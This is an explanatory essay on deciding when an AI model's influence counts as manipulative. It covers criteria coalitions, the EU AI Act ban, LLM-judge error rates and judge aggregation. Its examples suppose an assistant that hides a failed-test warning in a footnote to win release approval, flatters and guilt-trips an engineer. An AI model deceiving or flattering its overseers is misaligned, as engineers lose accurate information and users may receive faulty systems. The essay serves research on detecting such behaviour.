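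**Coalitions from votes.** Many families of sufficient coalitions can be described more briefly by giving each criterion a number of votes. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules from examples* (Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) compares criteria to voters with different voting power. A coalition suffices if its members have enough votes between them. Suppose covertness has two votes, the other criteria have one each, and a verdict of "manipulative" needs three. Covertness then suffices with any one other criterion, and without covertness all three others must hold. This rule flags every example behaviour except the plain argument. It suits someone who thinks covertness matters most but that open behaviour can still be manipulative.

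These votes differ from the weights in a weighted score because all of a criterion's votes count once its score reaches the threshold, and none count below it. The rule therefore remains non-compensatory.

Votes can express 150 of the 168 families, according to Ersek Uyanık's count. One of the other 18 is the rule "intent and covertness, or harm and incentive". To see why no votes can express it, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the votes of intent, covertness, harm and incentive, and let *T* be the number needed. Both named pairs suffice, so

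- *a* + *b* ≥ *T*
- *c* + *d* ≥ *T*

and adding these gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≥ 2*T*. But intent and harm do not suffice together, and neither do covertness and incentive, so

- *a* + *c* < *T*
- *b* + *d* < *T*

and adding these gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* < 2*T*. The two results contradict each other, so no such votes exist.

Investigators who can examine a system's behaviour closely might establish intent and covertness. Others might have only the training code and the record of outcomes, which can establish incentive and harm. A regulator could reasonably accept either pair but reject a mixed one, such as intent and harm.

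The opposite kind of rule, which joins two "or" pairs with "and", causes the same trouble. Ersek Uyanık's example is an examination board that passes students who do well in French or English, and also in maths or physics. Belahcène and colleagues describe a journalist who recommends cars that are good on cost or acceleration, and also on braking or road holding. The matching rule for manipulation would be "intent or incentive, and covertness or harm". It would treat intent and incentive as two signs of the same thing, which makes sense because they overlap so much. It would flag every example behaviour except the plain argument.

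Votes for pairs of criteria, added to votes for single criteria, can express all 18 exceptions. For "intent and covertness, or harm and incentive", each criterion gets one vote, each of the two named pairs gets a bonus vote, and the verdict requires three votes. Listing the coalitions is clearer, though. With more criteria, the share of families that votes for single criteria alone can express falls to about 43 percent with five criteria and about 3 percent with six. Adding votes for pairs covers every family with five criteria and about 98 percent with six. A team would have six criteria if it split harm into, say, financial, psychological and political harm.

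Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2021) also consider versions with vetoes in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*. A veto blocks the verdict when one score is extremely low, whatever the others are. For example, adding a veto for covertness below 0.15 to a two-of-four rule blocks the verdict for the plain argument, which scores 0.1, but not for the guilt appeal, which scores 0.2. A manipulation verdict then requires some covertness, but not as much as the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

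### Finding the coalitions by asking about cases

Ersek Uyanık advises against asking people for weights, because the same weights mean different things in different models. It is easier for a team to say whether a particular case is manipulative than which criteria matter most, and a well-chosen case shows whether one particular combination of criteria is enough for a manipulation verdict.

The example behaviours already work as questions of this kind. The hidden harmless nudge reaches only the thresholds for intent and covertness, so anyone who calls it manipulative accepts that those two are enough for a verdict of manipulation. The plain argument reaches the thresholds for intent and incentive, and calling it acceptable means denying that this pair is enough.

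One answer often determines the verdict for several coalitions. If intent and covertness suffice for a manipulation verdict, they still suffice when harm or incentive is present. If intent and incentive do not suffice together, neither suffices alone.

It is best to start with a pair. Exactly half of the 168 families make any given pair sufficient, so the first answer leaves 84 families either way. A question about a single criterion is less useful, because most people will say that it does not suffice, and 148 families remain. Here is one possible series of questions and answers:

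| Criteria that reach their thresholds | Example | Manipulative? | Families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, covertness | Hidden harmless nudge | Yes | 84 |
| Harm, incentive | A harmful habit that training rewarded and everyone can see | No | 36 |
| Intent, incentive | Plain argument | No | 18 |
| Covertness, incentive | Flattery that does no harm | No | 9 |
| Intent, harm, incentive | Open guilt appeal | Yes | 6 |
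| Intent, harm | A guilt appeal that training never rewarded | No | 3 |
| Covertness, harm, incentive | Habitual flattery | No | 1 |

After seven answers, one family remains. Its smallest coalitions are "intent and covertness" and "intent, harm and incentive", so influence is manipulative if it is deliberate and is either hidden or both harmful and rewarded. A team would probably not have guessed this rule by discussing which criterion is most important. Writing the rule out also lets the team object to it. Some members may find it odd that a guilt appeal counts as manipulative only if training rewarded it, and may want to change the answer that led to this.

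The mathematician Hansel proved in 1966 that ten questions are always enough to identify a rule for four criteria, and that some rules, including the three-of-four rule, need all ten. To confirm the three-of-four rule, a team must learn that each of the four sets of three criteria is enough for a manipulation verdict and that none of the six pairs is. None of these ten answers follows from the others.

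Ten questions are enough because the 16 possible coalitions, from the empty one to the full one, can be arranged in six chains in which each step adds one criterion. Two chains contain one coalition each, three contain three each, and one contains five. If the team works from the shortest chains to the longest, the earlier answers leave at most two coalitions undecided in each new chain. The two single-coalition chains need at most one question each and the other four need at most two each, for a total of at most ten.

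Ersek Uyanık found a series that averages 7.65 questions over all 168 families and needs ten for only four of them. No method based on yes-or-no answers could average less than 7.39, the base-2 logarithm of 168, so little improvement is possible.

The team can find the thresholds with similar questions. Under the rule from the seven answers, a deliberate influence with low harm and incentive is manipulative exactly when its covertness reaches the threshold. The team can first judge such a case with covertness of 0.5, then one with 0.25 if they called the first manipulative or 0.75 if they didn't, and keep halving the range. After five answers, the range is about 0.03 wide.

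All this assumes that people answer consistently and see each case as its designer does. The second assumption is less likely to hold here. Someone may call the harmless nudge manipulative because they think secretly steering a person is itself harmful. They would then be judging a case with intent, covertness and harm, but the team would treat their answer as a verdict on intent and covertness alone. To catch this, the team can ask people which of the four criteria they think the case meets before asking for a verdict.

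A team with a large record of past verdicts can also infer the rule from them. Belahcène and colleagues encode such a record as a logic problem, and a standard solver either finds thresholds and coalitions that reproduce every verdict or proves that none exist. Their method assumes that the record has no mistakes, so a single careless verdict can leave the solver without a solution. Ersek Uyanık describes a later variant that looks for the rule that violates the fewest constraints, which is more realistic for human judgements.

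### What the ordinary word settles

People who answer such questions rely partly on what "manipulative" means in ordinary language. The linguist Galit Sassoon distinguishes words that apply only when every relevant dimension is satisfied from words that apply when just one is. "Healthy" is an example of the first kind, since a person must be healthy in every respect that matters, and "sick" is an example of the second, since one serious illness is enough.

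A single false deadline can make a sales letter manipulative, however fair the rest of it is, just as a single illness can make a person sick. This comparison supports flagging a message for any one manipulative technique, such as a false deadline, a guilt trip or flattery, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they counted cues. It does not support flagging a technique because one of its four scores is high. Intent, covertness, harm and incentive are possible ingredients of each technique, and a technique may need several of them to count as manipulative.

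Ordinary language rules out some families, because none of the four criteria seems to be enough alone. If each were enough, manipulation would include every attempt to persuade (intent), every sales pitch (incentive), a typeface that makes readers trust a page without their noticing (covertness), and honest advice that turned out badly (harm). Excluding every family in which a single criterion is enough leaves 113 of the 166 non-trivial ones. If the plain argument is also acceptable, then intent and incentive are not enough together, and 72 families remain.

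Further study of the word "manipulation" may not narrow the families of rules to one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that words with several dimensions often permit more than one way of combining them. If that is true of "manipulation", speakers could disagree about whether the harmless nudge counts without misusing the word. Choosing among the remaining families then requires an argument about what the verdict is for.

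### Philosophical definitions as coalitions

**Intent and covertness.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence. Cardiff University's 2024 post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* calls their view perhaps the most influential of those based on intention. Their definition explains well why manipulation seems wrong even when nobody gets hurt, because people cannot refuse or argue with an influence they do not know about. Among the example behaviours, this combination flags the buried warning and the harmless nudge.

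If manipulation is defined as deliberate, hidden influence, the definition covers both the nudge and a surprise party, which few people would complain about. A defender can answer that both are manipulation, but harmless and perhaps permissible. That answer is fine for a philosophical definition, but it works less well when the verdict serves as a penalty in training, because the penalty applies whether or not the influence was permissible.

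Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to requiring covertness because they often work even on people who recognize them. Cardiff University's post cites a study of website users titled "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it", a quote from one participant. The two-part definition requires covertness, so it does not count an open guilt trip as manipulative.

One could reply that guilt trips are less open than they look. Franklin and colleagues discuss a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where the person is likely to be unaware of at least one of three things: the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effect on their decision. The engineer in the guilt appeal knows about the attempt and probably understands how it works, but may not realize how much it has shifted their decision. On this definition, the appeal could get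 a high covertness score instead of 0.2.

This preserves the covertness requirement, but it would also raise the plain argument's covertness score, because people are often unaware of how strongly an honest argument has affected them. The three-part definition also contains its own verdict rule, under which one hidden aspect is enough for covertness. A tester who instead scored covertness by the *least* hidden of the three aspects would give the same guilt appeal a low score. The choice between "and" and "or" therefore arises within the criteria as well as between them.

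Cardiff University's post uses automated A/B testing to argue against definitions of manipulation based on intent. An A/B test shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen users and measures which version works better. Software can run such tests and adopt the winner without anyone looking at it. A designer who only wants a good page may therefore end up with one that exploits its visitors. Many people would call that page manipulative, although nobody intended it to be.

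How much this counts against requiring intent depends on whose intent the tester scores. The designer's intent to exploit visitors is close to 0. But the testing software systematically keeps whatever sells more, and under a purely behavioural definition of intent, like that of Carroll and colleagues, some of that selection might count as pursuing a goal. The example is a stronger objection to definitions that require a human with bad motives.

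The philosopher Marcia Baron has suggested replacing the requirement of an intent to manipulate with a weaker one, recklessness. A person who influences others recklessly wants a result and does not care enough about how they get it. Cardiff University's post similarly recommends an account based on indifference. This would change what the intent score measures but not which scores the rule combines. Habitual flattery scores 0.2 for intent because the assistant does not plan its effect. Its score for recklessness could be much higher, since the assistant flatters the engineer regardless of what that does to the engineer's judgement. The "intent and covertness" rule would then flag flattery too. But it is unclear what caring would amount to in a language model, so a tester would have to look for behavioural signs, such as whether the assistant stops flattering when an engineer is about to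 overlook a failed test.

Robert Noggle's theory instead sets a stricter test for intent. According to Cardiff University's post, manipulators intend to make their victims commit a mistake. The assistant that argues openly and fairly for release would score low on this kind of intent, as would the one that arranges results to keep the engineer reading, because neither aims to cause a mistake. The buried warning would score high, and so would the guilt appeal if it was meant to make the engineer give the team's lost weekends too much weight. Intent defined this way might be enough for a manipulation verdict, even without covertness. But testers would have to decide what counts as a mistake, which is often harder than deciding whether something was hidden.

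**Incentive as a third requirement.** Franklin and colleagues, following Carroll and colleagues, look for incentive as well as intent and covertness. Of the example behaviours, only the buried warning meets all three, since the nudge has an incentive score of 0.4. Requiring incentive protects helpful assistants from being flagged for small, unrewarded arrangements, but it also clears a system that deliberately and secretly misleads someone without being rewarded. Because incentive is mostly evidence for intent, a stricter intent threshold seems likely to provide most of the same protection.

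**Coalitions with harm.** Replacing intent with harm gives the coalition "covertness and harm", which flags the buried warning and habitual flattery. This suits a developer who wants to remove bad effects without needing to blame anyone. It is too broad for an accusation, because a formatting error that hid a failed test would count as manipulation.

Combining intent with harm instead of covertness covers guilt trips, but it also covers open threats, which most people would call coercion, and sincere recommendations that went wrong. Harm and incentive together are easier to establish from outside than any combination that includes intent. But this pair also covers cases that aren't manipulation, such as an app that openly sells an unhealthy product.

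Requiring all four criteria avoids all of these false alarms. But it also requires proof of all four, and proof of intent and harm, the hardest two to establish, may be unavailable until long after the influence has happened. Akbulut and colleagues could not deliberately harm their participants, so a study like theirs could never produce a verdict under this rule.

Some writers in digital ethics don't specify which combination of features makes an influence manipulative. They give a long list of features, such as undermining autonomy or causing harm, and call an influence manipulative if it has some or all of them. Cardiff University's post raises two main objections. The first, a practical one, is that a designer who tries to remove one feature may make another worse, for instance when full transparency conflicts with preventing harm. The second is that two influences could both count as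 manipulative without sharing any feature, so it is unclear why they should face the same ban or punishment.

The second objection is a good argument against any-is-enough, which gives the plain argument and a purely accidental harm the same verdict for unrelated reasons. It is weaker against count rules. Under the three-of-four rule, for example, any two flagged behaviours have at least two criteria in common. The objection does apply to "intent and covertness, or harm and incentive", because the two pairs share no criterion. A regulator who adopts that rule should explain why both pairs count as manipulation.

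### The European ban as a rule

The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) has four main conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
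3. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they divide each ban into conditions that must all be met. The article's ban therefore applies only when every condition is met, though the second and third conditions can each be met in more than one way. A 2026 amendment added two bans to the Act but, according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, rolled back nothing already in force.

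In terms of the four criteria, harm is required, along with either covertness or intent. "Subliminal" corresponds roughly to high covertness and "purposefully manipulative" to high intent, while incentive is not considered. The match is approximate because none of the four scores measures whether the person would have decided differently without the influence. Deception also has no exact equivalent among the criteria, although it usually involves hiding something.

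The ban may not require intent, even though it uses the word "purposefully". The third condition can be met by an effect instead of an objective, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. This matters for trained systems, because their developers can usually say truthfully that they never wanted manipulation. If the report is right, covertness and harm can be enough, and the ban can cover habitual flattery as well as planned deception.

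The table compares the definitions, still with every threshold at 0.5.

| Definition | Criteria that must hold | Example behaviours covered |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Intent and covertness | Buried warning, harmless nudge |
| Franklin and colleagues | Incentive, intent and covertness | Buried warning |
| Article 5(1)(a), approximately | Harm, with intent or covertness | Buried warning, guilt appeal, flattery |

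The philosophical definition and the law agree only on the buried warning. The law leaves out the harmless nudge, which is reasonable because a ban with heavy penalties needs a stronger justification than calling something manipulation. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

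The law cannot replace a developer's own rule for training, because it mostly applies after release. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* exempt research and development before release, even when developers experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should still take proportionate measures before release, such as safe design and technical safeguards, so that it does not manipulate users in ways likely to cause significant harm. But the guidelines don't specify how to score individual conversations during training.

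Even the three behaviours in the last row of the table might fall outside the ban in practice. Their harm scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the bar for the ban as high and partly subjective. If "significant harm" corresponds to a score of 0.7, the law covers none of the five behaviours, although its sufficient coalitions are the same.

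## Setting thresholds when the scores are uncertain

A judge that scores behaviours, usually a language model, will sometimes miss a criterion that is present or report one that is absent. The same error rate can produce few wrong verdicts under one rule and many under another, so a team needs to know how scoring errors affect its verdicts before it sets thresholds.

### Error rates by rule

Suppose each score reaches its threshold 90 percent of the time when its criterion is present and 5 percent of the time when it is absent. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake about covertness doesn't change the chance of a mistake about harm.

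If a behaviour meets all four criteria and each score is independently right with probability 0.9, the all-must-hold rule catches it only when all four scores are right, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The three-of-four rule also catches it when exactly one score is wrong. This can happen in four ways, each with a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, which adds 29 percentage points and brings the total to about 95 percent.

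The any-is-enough rule is the most prone to false alarms. It clears a behaviour that meets no criterion only if none of the four scores is a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. The rule therefore wrongly flags 19 percent of such behaviours.

Honest persuasion is a harder case, because intent and incentive are truly present. The three-of-four rule is then one mistake away from a false verdict. It flags an honest argument if the judge detects intent and incentive and also sees covertness or harm that isn't there:

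0.9² × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.079

The judge could also miss one of the real criteria and wrongly see both of the others, but this adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The total is about 8 percent.

| Rule | Flags when all four criteria are present | Flags honest persuasion | Flags when no criterion is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-hold | 66% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| Intent and covertness | 81% | 4.5% | 0.25% |
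| Three-of-four | 95% | 8% | 0.05% |
| Two-of-four | 99.6% | 83% | 1.4% |
| Any-is-enough | 99.99% | 99% | 19% |

An 8 percent error rate can make most flags false when honest arguments far outnumber manipulative ones. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 summaries argue honestly for release and 20 meet all four criteria. The three-of-four rule flags about 78 honest summaries and 19 manipulative ones, so about four in five of its flags are wrong. The all-must-hold rule flags about 2 honest summaries and 13 manipulative ones, but misses the other 7.

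Lowering the thresholds can keep a strict rule from missing too many true cases. For the all-must-hold rule to catch 95 percent of them, the judge must detect each criterion 98.7 percent of the time. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, thresholds low enough to achieve this raise the false alarm rate on each criterion from 5 to about 24 percent. The rule then flags about 6 percent of honest arguments, slightly fewer than three-of-four flags with the original thresholds. But the two rules differ on a guilt appeal that truly meets every criterion except covertness. Three-of-four flags it 74 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the all-must-hold rule with lower thresholds. It therefore makes sense to choose the rule based on what should count as manipulation, then use the thresholds to control errors.

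A plain average is less sensitive to independent errors because they partly cancel out. Suppose a behaviour's true score is 0.6 on all four criteria, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score reaches 0.5 about 84 percent of the time, but all four do so only about half the time. The error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average reaches 0.5 about 98 percent of the time. A single wrong score can change the geometric mean much more. If a judge mistakenly gives the buried warning 0 for harm, the geometric mean of the warning's scores falls from 0.74 to 0, while their plain average falls only from 0.75 to 0.60.

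### When one judge scores everything

These figures assume independent errors, which is unlikely when one model scores all four criteria. If the model overlooks the footnote on the last page, it will miss the intent, the covertness and the harm. An off-putting tone may also lead it to raise every score.

Researchers who study human examiners call this second pattern *halo*, in which an overall impression affects every sub-score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for it in 12 language models that graded student essays on several competencies. After accounting for essay quality, the study still found correlations between the sub-scores a model gave in a single answer. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Trained human scorers may be no better, since a comparison on the same essays found no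 credible evidence that the models showed more halo.

The all-must-hold rule looks better when the judge tends to miss several criteria in the same case. In a modified version of the example, each criterion still has a 90 percent detection rate, but in 5 percent of true cases the judge overlooks the manipulation and misses all four criteria. If the remaining misses are independent, the all-must-hold rule catches 77 percent of true cases instead of 66, and three-of-four catches 94 percent instead of 95.

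Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose each criterion still has a 5 percent false alarm rate, but the judge forms a bad impression of 2.5 percent of honest arguments and marks every criterion as present for them. The all-must-hold rule then flags about 2.6 percent of honest arguments, up from 0.2 percent. The rule's main advantage was that independent false alarms almost never coincide, but a single bad impression can trigger all of them at once.

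Scoring each criterion in a separate request is a simple precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. Language models judging the same items gave the same answer as Jev 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. A team can check its own judge by having people score a sample and counting how often the judge gets two or more criteria wrong in the same case.

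Such a sample also helps set the thresholds, because some judges are much stricter than others. The 12 models Sunkavalli tested agreed about equally well with human graders on which essays were better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under one strict model's scores. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct for that model's average strictness cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent of all essays then passed under the model's scores after they had failed under the human scores.

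The meaning of a 0.5 threshold therefore depends on the judge that applies it. It can also change when a provider updates the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, graded the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Sunkavalli found that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to reveal four of the five version changes in the study. A team could do the same with 20 manipulation cases before relying on old thresholds.

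### From four probabilities to one

Suppose each score is the probability that its criterion holds. If intent, covertness, harm and incentive are each 80 percent likely, how likely is it that all four hold?

If they are independent, the answer is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Without independence, it can be anything from 20 to 80 percent.

The probability that all four criteria hold is at most 80 percent, because it cannot exceed the probability of intent alone or of any other single criterion. It reaches 80 percent if the criteria always hold or fail together.

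Each criterion fails with a probability of 20 percent, and the probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum, 4 × 20 = 80 percent. So all four hold at least 20 percent of the time. They hold exactly 20 percent of the time, the lower bound, when no two criteria fail in the same case.

For *n* criteria with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the *Fréchet inequalities*:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

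Kreinovich and Baral (2017) derive both bounds in *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* and note that every value between them is possible. The individual probabilities alone therefore cannot narrow the range.

Software still needs a single number. Giannini, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms*, list three basic versions of "and" for values between 0 and 1. Here the minimum gives 80 percent, the product 41 percent, and the *Łukasiewicz* operation, which is the lower Fréchet bound, 20 percent. Each reflects a different assumption about how the criteria are related. The log-sigmoid method in some training experiments uses the product and so assumes independence. Kreinovich and Baral show that the Łukasiewicz operation is the only one within the bounds that is convex, which makes large calculations efficient. That is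 a good reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that failures never overlap, which the operation assumes.

The range can be too wide to support a verdict. If the buried warning's scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 were all probabilities, the chance that all four criteria hold would be 30 percent assuming independence, but anywhere from 0 to 60 percent without that assumption. The chance that intent and covertness both hold would be 63 percent assuming independence and between 60 and 70 percent without it. A rule that requires fewer criteria therefore depends less on guesses about how they are related.

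### The conjunction problem in legal proof

The buried warning passes a threshold of 0.5 on every criterion, but if the criteria are independent, it probably does not meet all four. Courts face the same problem in most civil cases, where a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. The law divides each claim into elements, such as a breach of duty, the damage, and a causal link between them. If each of these three elements is 60 percent likely and they are independent, the whole claim is only 21.6 percent likely. It is then unclear whether the plaintiff should win because each element was proved or lose because the whole claim is probably false.

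Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, credit L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable* with starting the debate over the conjunction problem, in which each element of a case is probable but all of them together are not. Cohen took the problem as evidence that ordinary probability theory does not apply to legal proof. Schwartz and Sober know of no empirical study showing that it leads real juries to wrong verdicts, perhaps because jurors think about the whole story. By contrast, monitoring software that only checks whether each of four criteria is more likely than not will flag a case in which each is 60 percent likely, even though the chance that all four hold is only 13 percent if they are independent.

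Schwartz and Sober's reply builds on a 1986 article by Dale Nance. The puzzle arises only if proving every element is sufficient to win. If it is only necessary, the plaintiff must also prove the claim as a whole, and the contradiction disappears. They found that jury instructions in most American jurisdictions are compatible with this reading. However, it raises the standard for the elements. If a claim has four independent and equally likely elements, each must be about 84 percent likely for the whole claim to reach 50 percent. For a manipulation verdict, the individual thresholds would then only rule cases out, and the tester would still have to estimate how likely it is that all the required criteria are met.

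Requiring all four criteria to hold together is less demanding than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests, because the criteria usually support each other. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). A tester might put incentive at 0.8, intent given the incentive at 0.9, covertness given both at 0.9, and harm given all three at 0.85, which gives a joint probability of 0.55. Each criterion taken alone could still be 80 percent likely, and treating the four as independent would then give 0.41.

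Charles Nesson defends deciding each element separately. If A is 70 percent likely, B is 60 percent likely and the two are independent, "A and B" is only 42 percent likely, but it is still the most likely of the four combinations (the others are 28, 18 and 12 percent). Schwartz and Sober answer that a defendant doesn't have to pick one of the other three, because any of them defeats the claim and together they have a probability of 58 percent. Nesson's approach would keep the all-must-hold rule and set each threshold at 0.5. That might be tolerable when a flag only triggers a second look, but it seems unfair as a basis for punishing a company.

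Levmore (2001), in *Conjunction and Aggregation*, suggests that requiring jurors to agree unanimously or by a large majority can take the place of multiplying probabilities, because when several people agree, we may reasonably be more confident than any of them is alone. A manipulation verdict could similarly rest on agreement among several judges without multiplying each judge's probabilities. But this works only if the judges add information. Ten runs of a model that overlooks footnotes would all make the same mistake.

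Kevin Clermont replaces probability with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. A claim is then as strong as its weakest element, so a claim with fault at 60 percent and causation at 70 percent has a strength of 60 percent. Schwartz and Sober object that this treats the stronger element as if it were certain. Their objection seems right for scores that express doubt, but weaker for scores that express degrees. If an engineer certainly missed most of what the assistant was doing, a covertness score of 0.9 measures how much was hidden, not the probability that anything was. Taking the lowest score is then a reasonable way to describe how fully the behaviour fits the definition. It is a mistake if an intent score of 0.7 means there is a 30 percent chance that the assistant had no plan.

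In Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's account, the jury compares explanations of the evidence as a whole, chooses the best, and then checks whether it contains every element. A tester would compare "the assistant hid failures to get the release approved" with "the assistant uses a clumsy layout" and "the assistant copied an old report". This accounts for links between the criteria without multiplication. But if the three explanations are 40, 30 and 30 percent likely, manipulation is the best single explanation but probably false, because the innocent explanations total 60 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that Edward Cheng's version, which compares probabilities directly, faces the same objection. A tester could instead weigh all the evidence at once and ask whether manipulation is more likely than all the innocent explanations combined.

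Of these replies, the one from Nance, Schwartz and Sober seems best suited to verdicts with serious consequences, because it yields a probability for the accusation itself. That probability also helps set the final threshold. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a verdict against the accused minimizes expected cost when

P(guilty) ÷ P(innocent) > cost of a false conviction ÷ cost of a false acquittal

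The threshold is 90 percent if a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, and 50 percent if they are equally bad. A regulator considering a ban might accept the nine-to-one ratio. The engineer deciding on a release might reverse it, which lowers the threshold to 10 percent, because an unnecessary review takes an hour and a missed warning could put a faulty system into use. The buried warning, at 30 percent assuming independence, would justify the engineer's review but not the regulator's ban.

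### When intent cannot be scored

Sometimes a criterion has no usable score. This will happen most often with intent, since an outside tester may see only a few messages. The tester can then score intent as zero, presume it from the other criteria, or call it undetermined.

Under the all-must-hold rule, scoring intent as zero whenever nobody can establish it always clears the behaviour. If the assistant really was burying warnings, that error harms the engineer and the eventual users. Scoring it this way also gives developers a reason not to collect evidence of intent.

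Scoring intent as zero when evidence is missing treats a lack of evidence for intent as evidence that there was none. Philosophical work on legal proof offers some support for favouring the accused when evidence is thin. Nance holds that a defendant should not be liable if reasonably expected evidence is missing, and David Kaye would lower the probability of liability in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works best when the accuser could well be at fault for the missing evidence. An AI developer usually controls the logs and the model, so there is less reason to count missing evidence in its favour.

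The opposite policy is to presume intent whenever covertness, harm and incentive all reach their thresholds. This flags the buried warning but also habitual flattery, whose true intent score is only 0.2. Errors now count against the developer, and the intent criterion no longer affects the verdict. A fairer version lets the developer, who is best placed to supply the missing evidence, rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the assistant leaves failures on the last page even when told that engineers read that page first.

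Some teams assume a value for intent without noticing. If a judge leaves intent blank and the software averages the other three scores, the result is the same as if the judge had given intent the average of those three. The harmless nudge's score then drops from 0.55 to 0.47, below a cut-off of 0.5, only because its harm and incentive scores are low.

A tester can check whether a behaviour is undetermined by working out the verdict with the lowest possible intent score and again with the highest. If the two verdicts match, the missing score doesn't matter. The table shows the results for the five example behaviours, with every threshold at 0.5.

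| Behaviour, intent unknown | All-must-hold | Three-of-four | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried warning | Undetermined | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Open guilt appeal | Not manipulative | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Habitual flattery | Undetermined | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Hidden harmless nudge | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Undetermined |
| Plain argument | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Undetermined |

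Under the three-of-four rule, the verdict depends on intent for only one of the five behaviours. This helps when intent is hard to establish, but it is possible only because the rule flags flattery even when nobody planned it.

The judge must also be able to decline to answer. Rao and Callison-Burch gave most of their judges a "cannot assess" option, but one setup had to choose a level every time. They excluded abstentions when calculating accuracy. This is reasonable for comparing judges on the cases they answered, but a judge could look accurate by abstaining on hard cases, so a team should also check how often each judge abstains.

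What happens after an "undetermined" verdict determines who bears the risk of error. If a company holds back the assistant's summary until a person has reviewed it, the company accepts a delay and the engineer is protected. If a regulator can act only on a finding of manipulation, "undetermined" has the same effect as a score of zero, and users bear the risk. In training, the developer must either penalize the system or not, so "undetermined" becomes one of the other two policies unless the developer drops the example. If the developer drops these examples, the model learns nothing from the cases that were hardest to judge.

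## Combining several judges

A team that doubts its judge can ask several judges and go with the majority, but it must then decide what they vote on. In *criterion voting*, the judges vote on each criterion and the team applies its verdict rule to the majority findings. In *verdict voting*, each judge applies the rule alone and the team takes the majority verdict. The two procedures can give opposite results even when every judge reasons correctly.

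Suppose three judges assess the buried warning under the all-must-hold rule. Judge A attributes the footnote to clumsy layout and rejects intent. Judge B believes engineers always check the last page and rejects covertness. Judge C trusts a later test to catch the fault and rejects harm. Each judge accepts the other three criteria.

| | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Incentive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
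| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not manipulative |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not manipulative |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not manipulative |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not manipulative |

The buried warning is manipulative under criterion voting, because each of the four criteria gets a majority, but under verdict voting the panel unanimously finds it not manipulative. The company could therefore truthfully report either that its panel found every element of manipulation or that no judge thought the assistant had manipulated anyone.

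Under the any-is-enough rule, the disagreement is reversed. Suppose judge A finds only intent in a behaviour, judge B only covertness and judge C only harm, while nobody finds an incentive. All three judges call the behaviour manipulative, because one criterion is enough. But no criterion gets a majority, so voting on each criterion separately gives a verdict of not manipulative.

### From courts to committees

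The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) retells their example. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if the contract ruled out a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point has a majority, but two of the three judges reject liability. Kornhauser later named this the *doctrinal paradox*, because legal doctrine ties the verdict to the two points. A 1921 article by Vacca contains a similar case.

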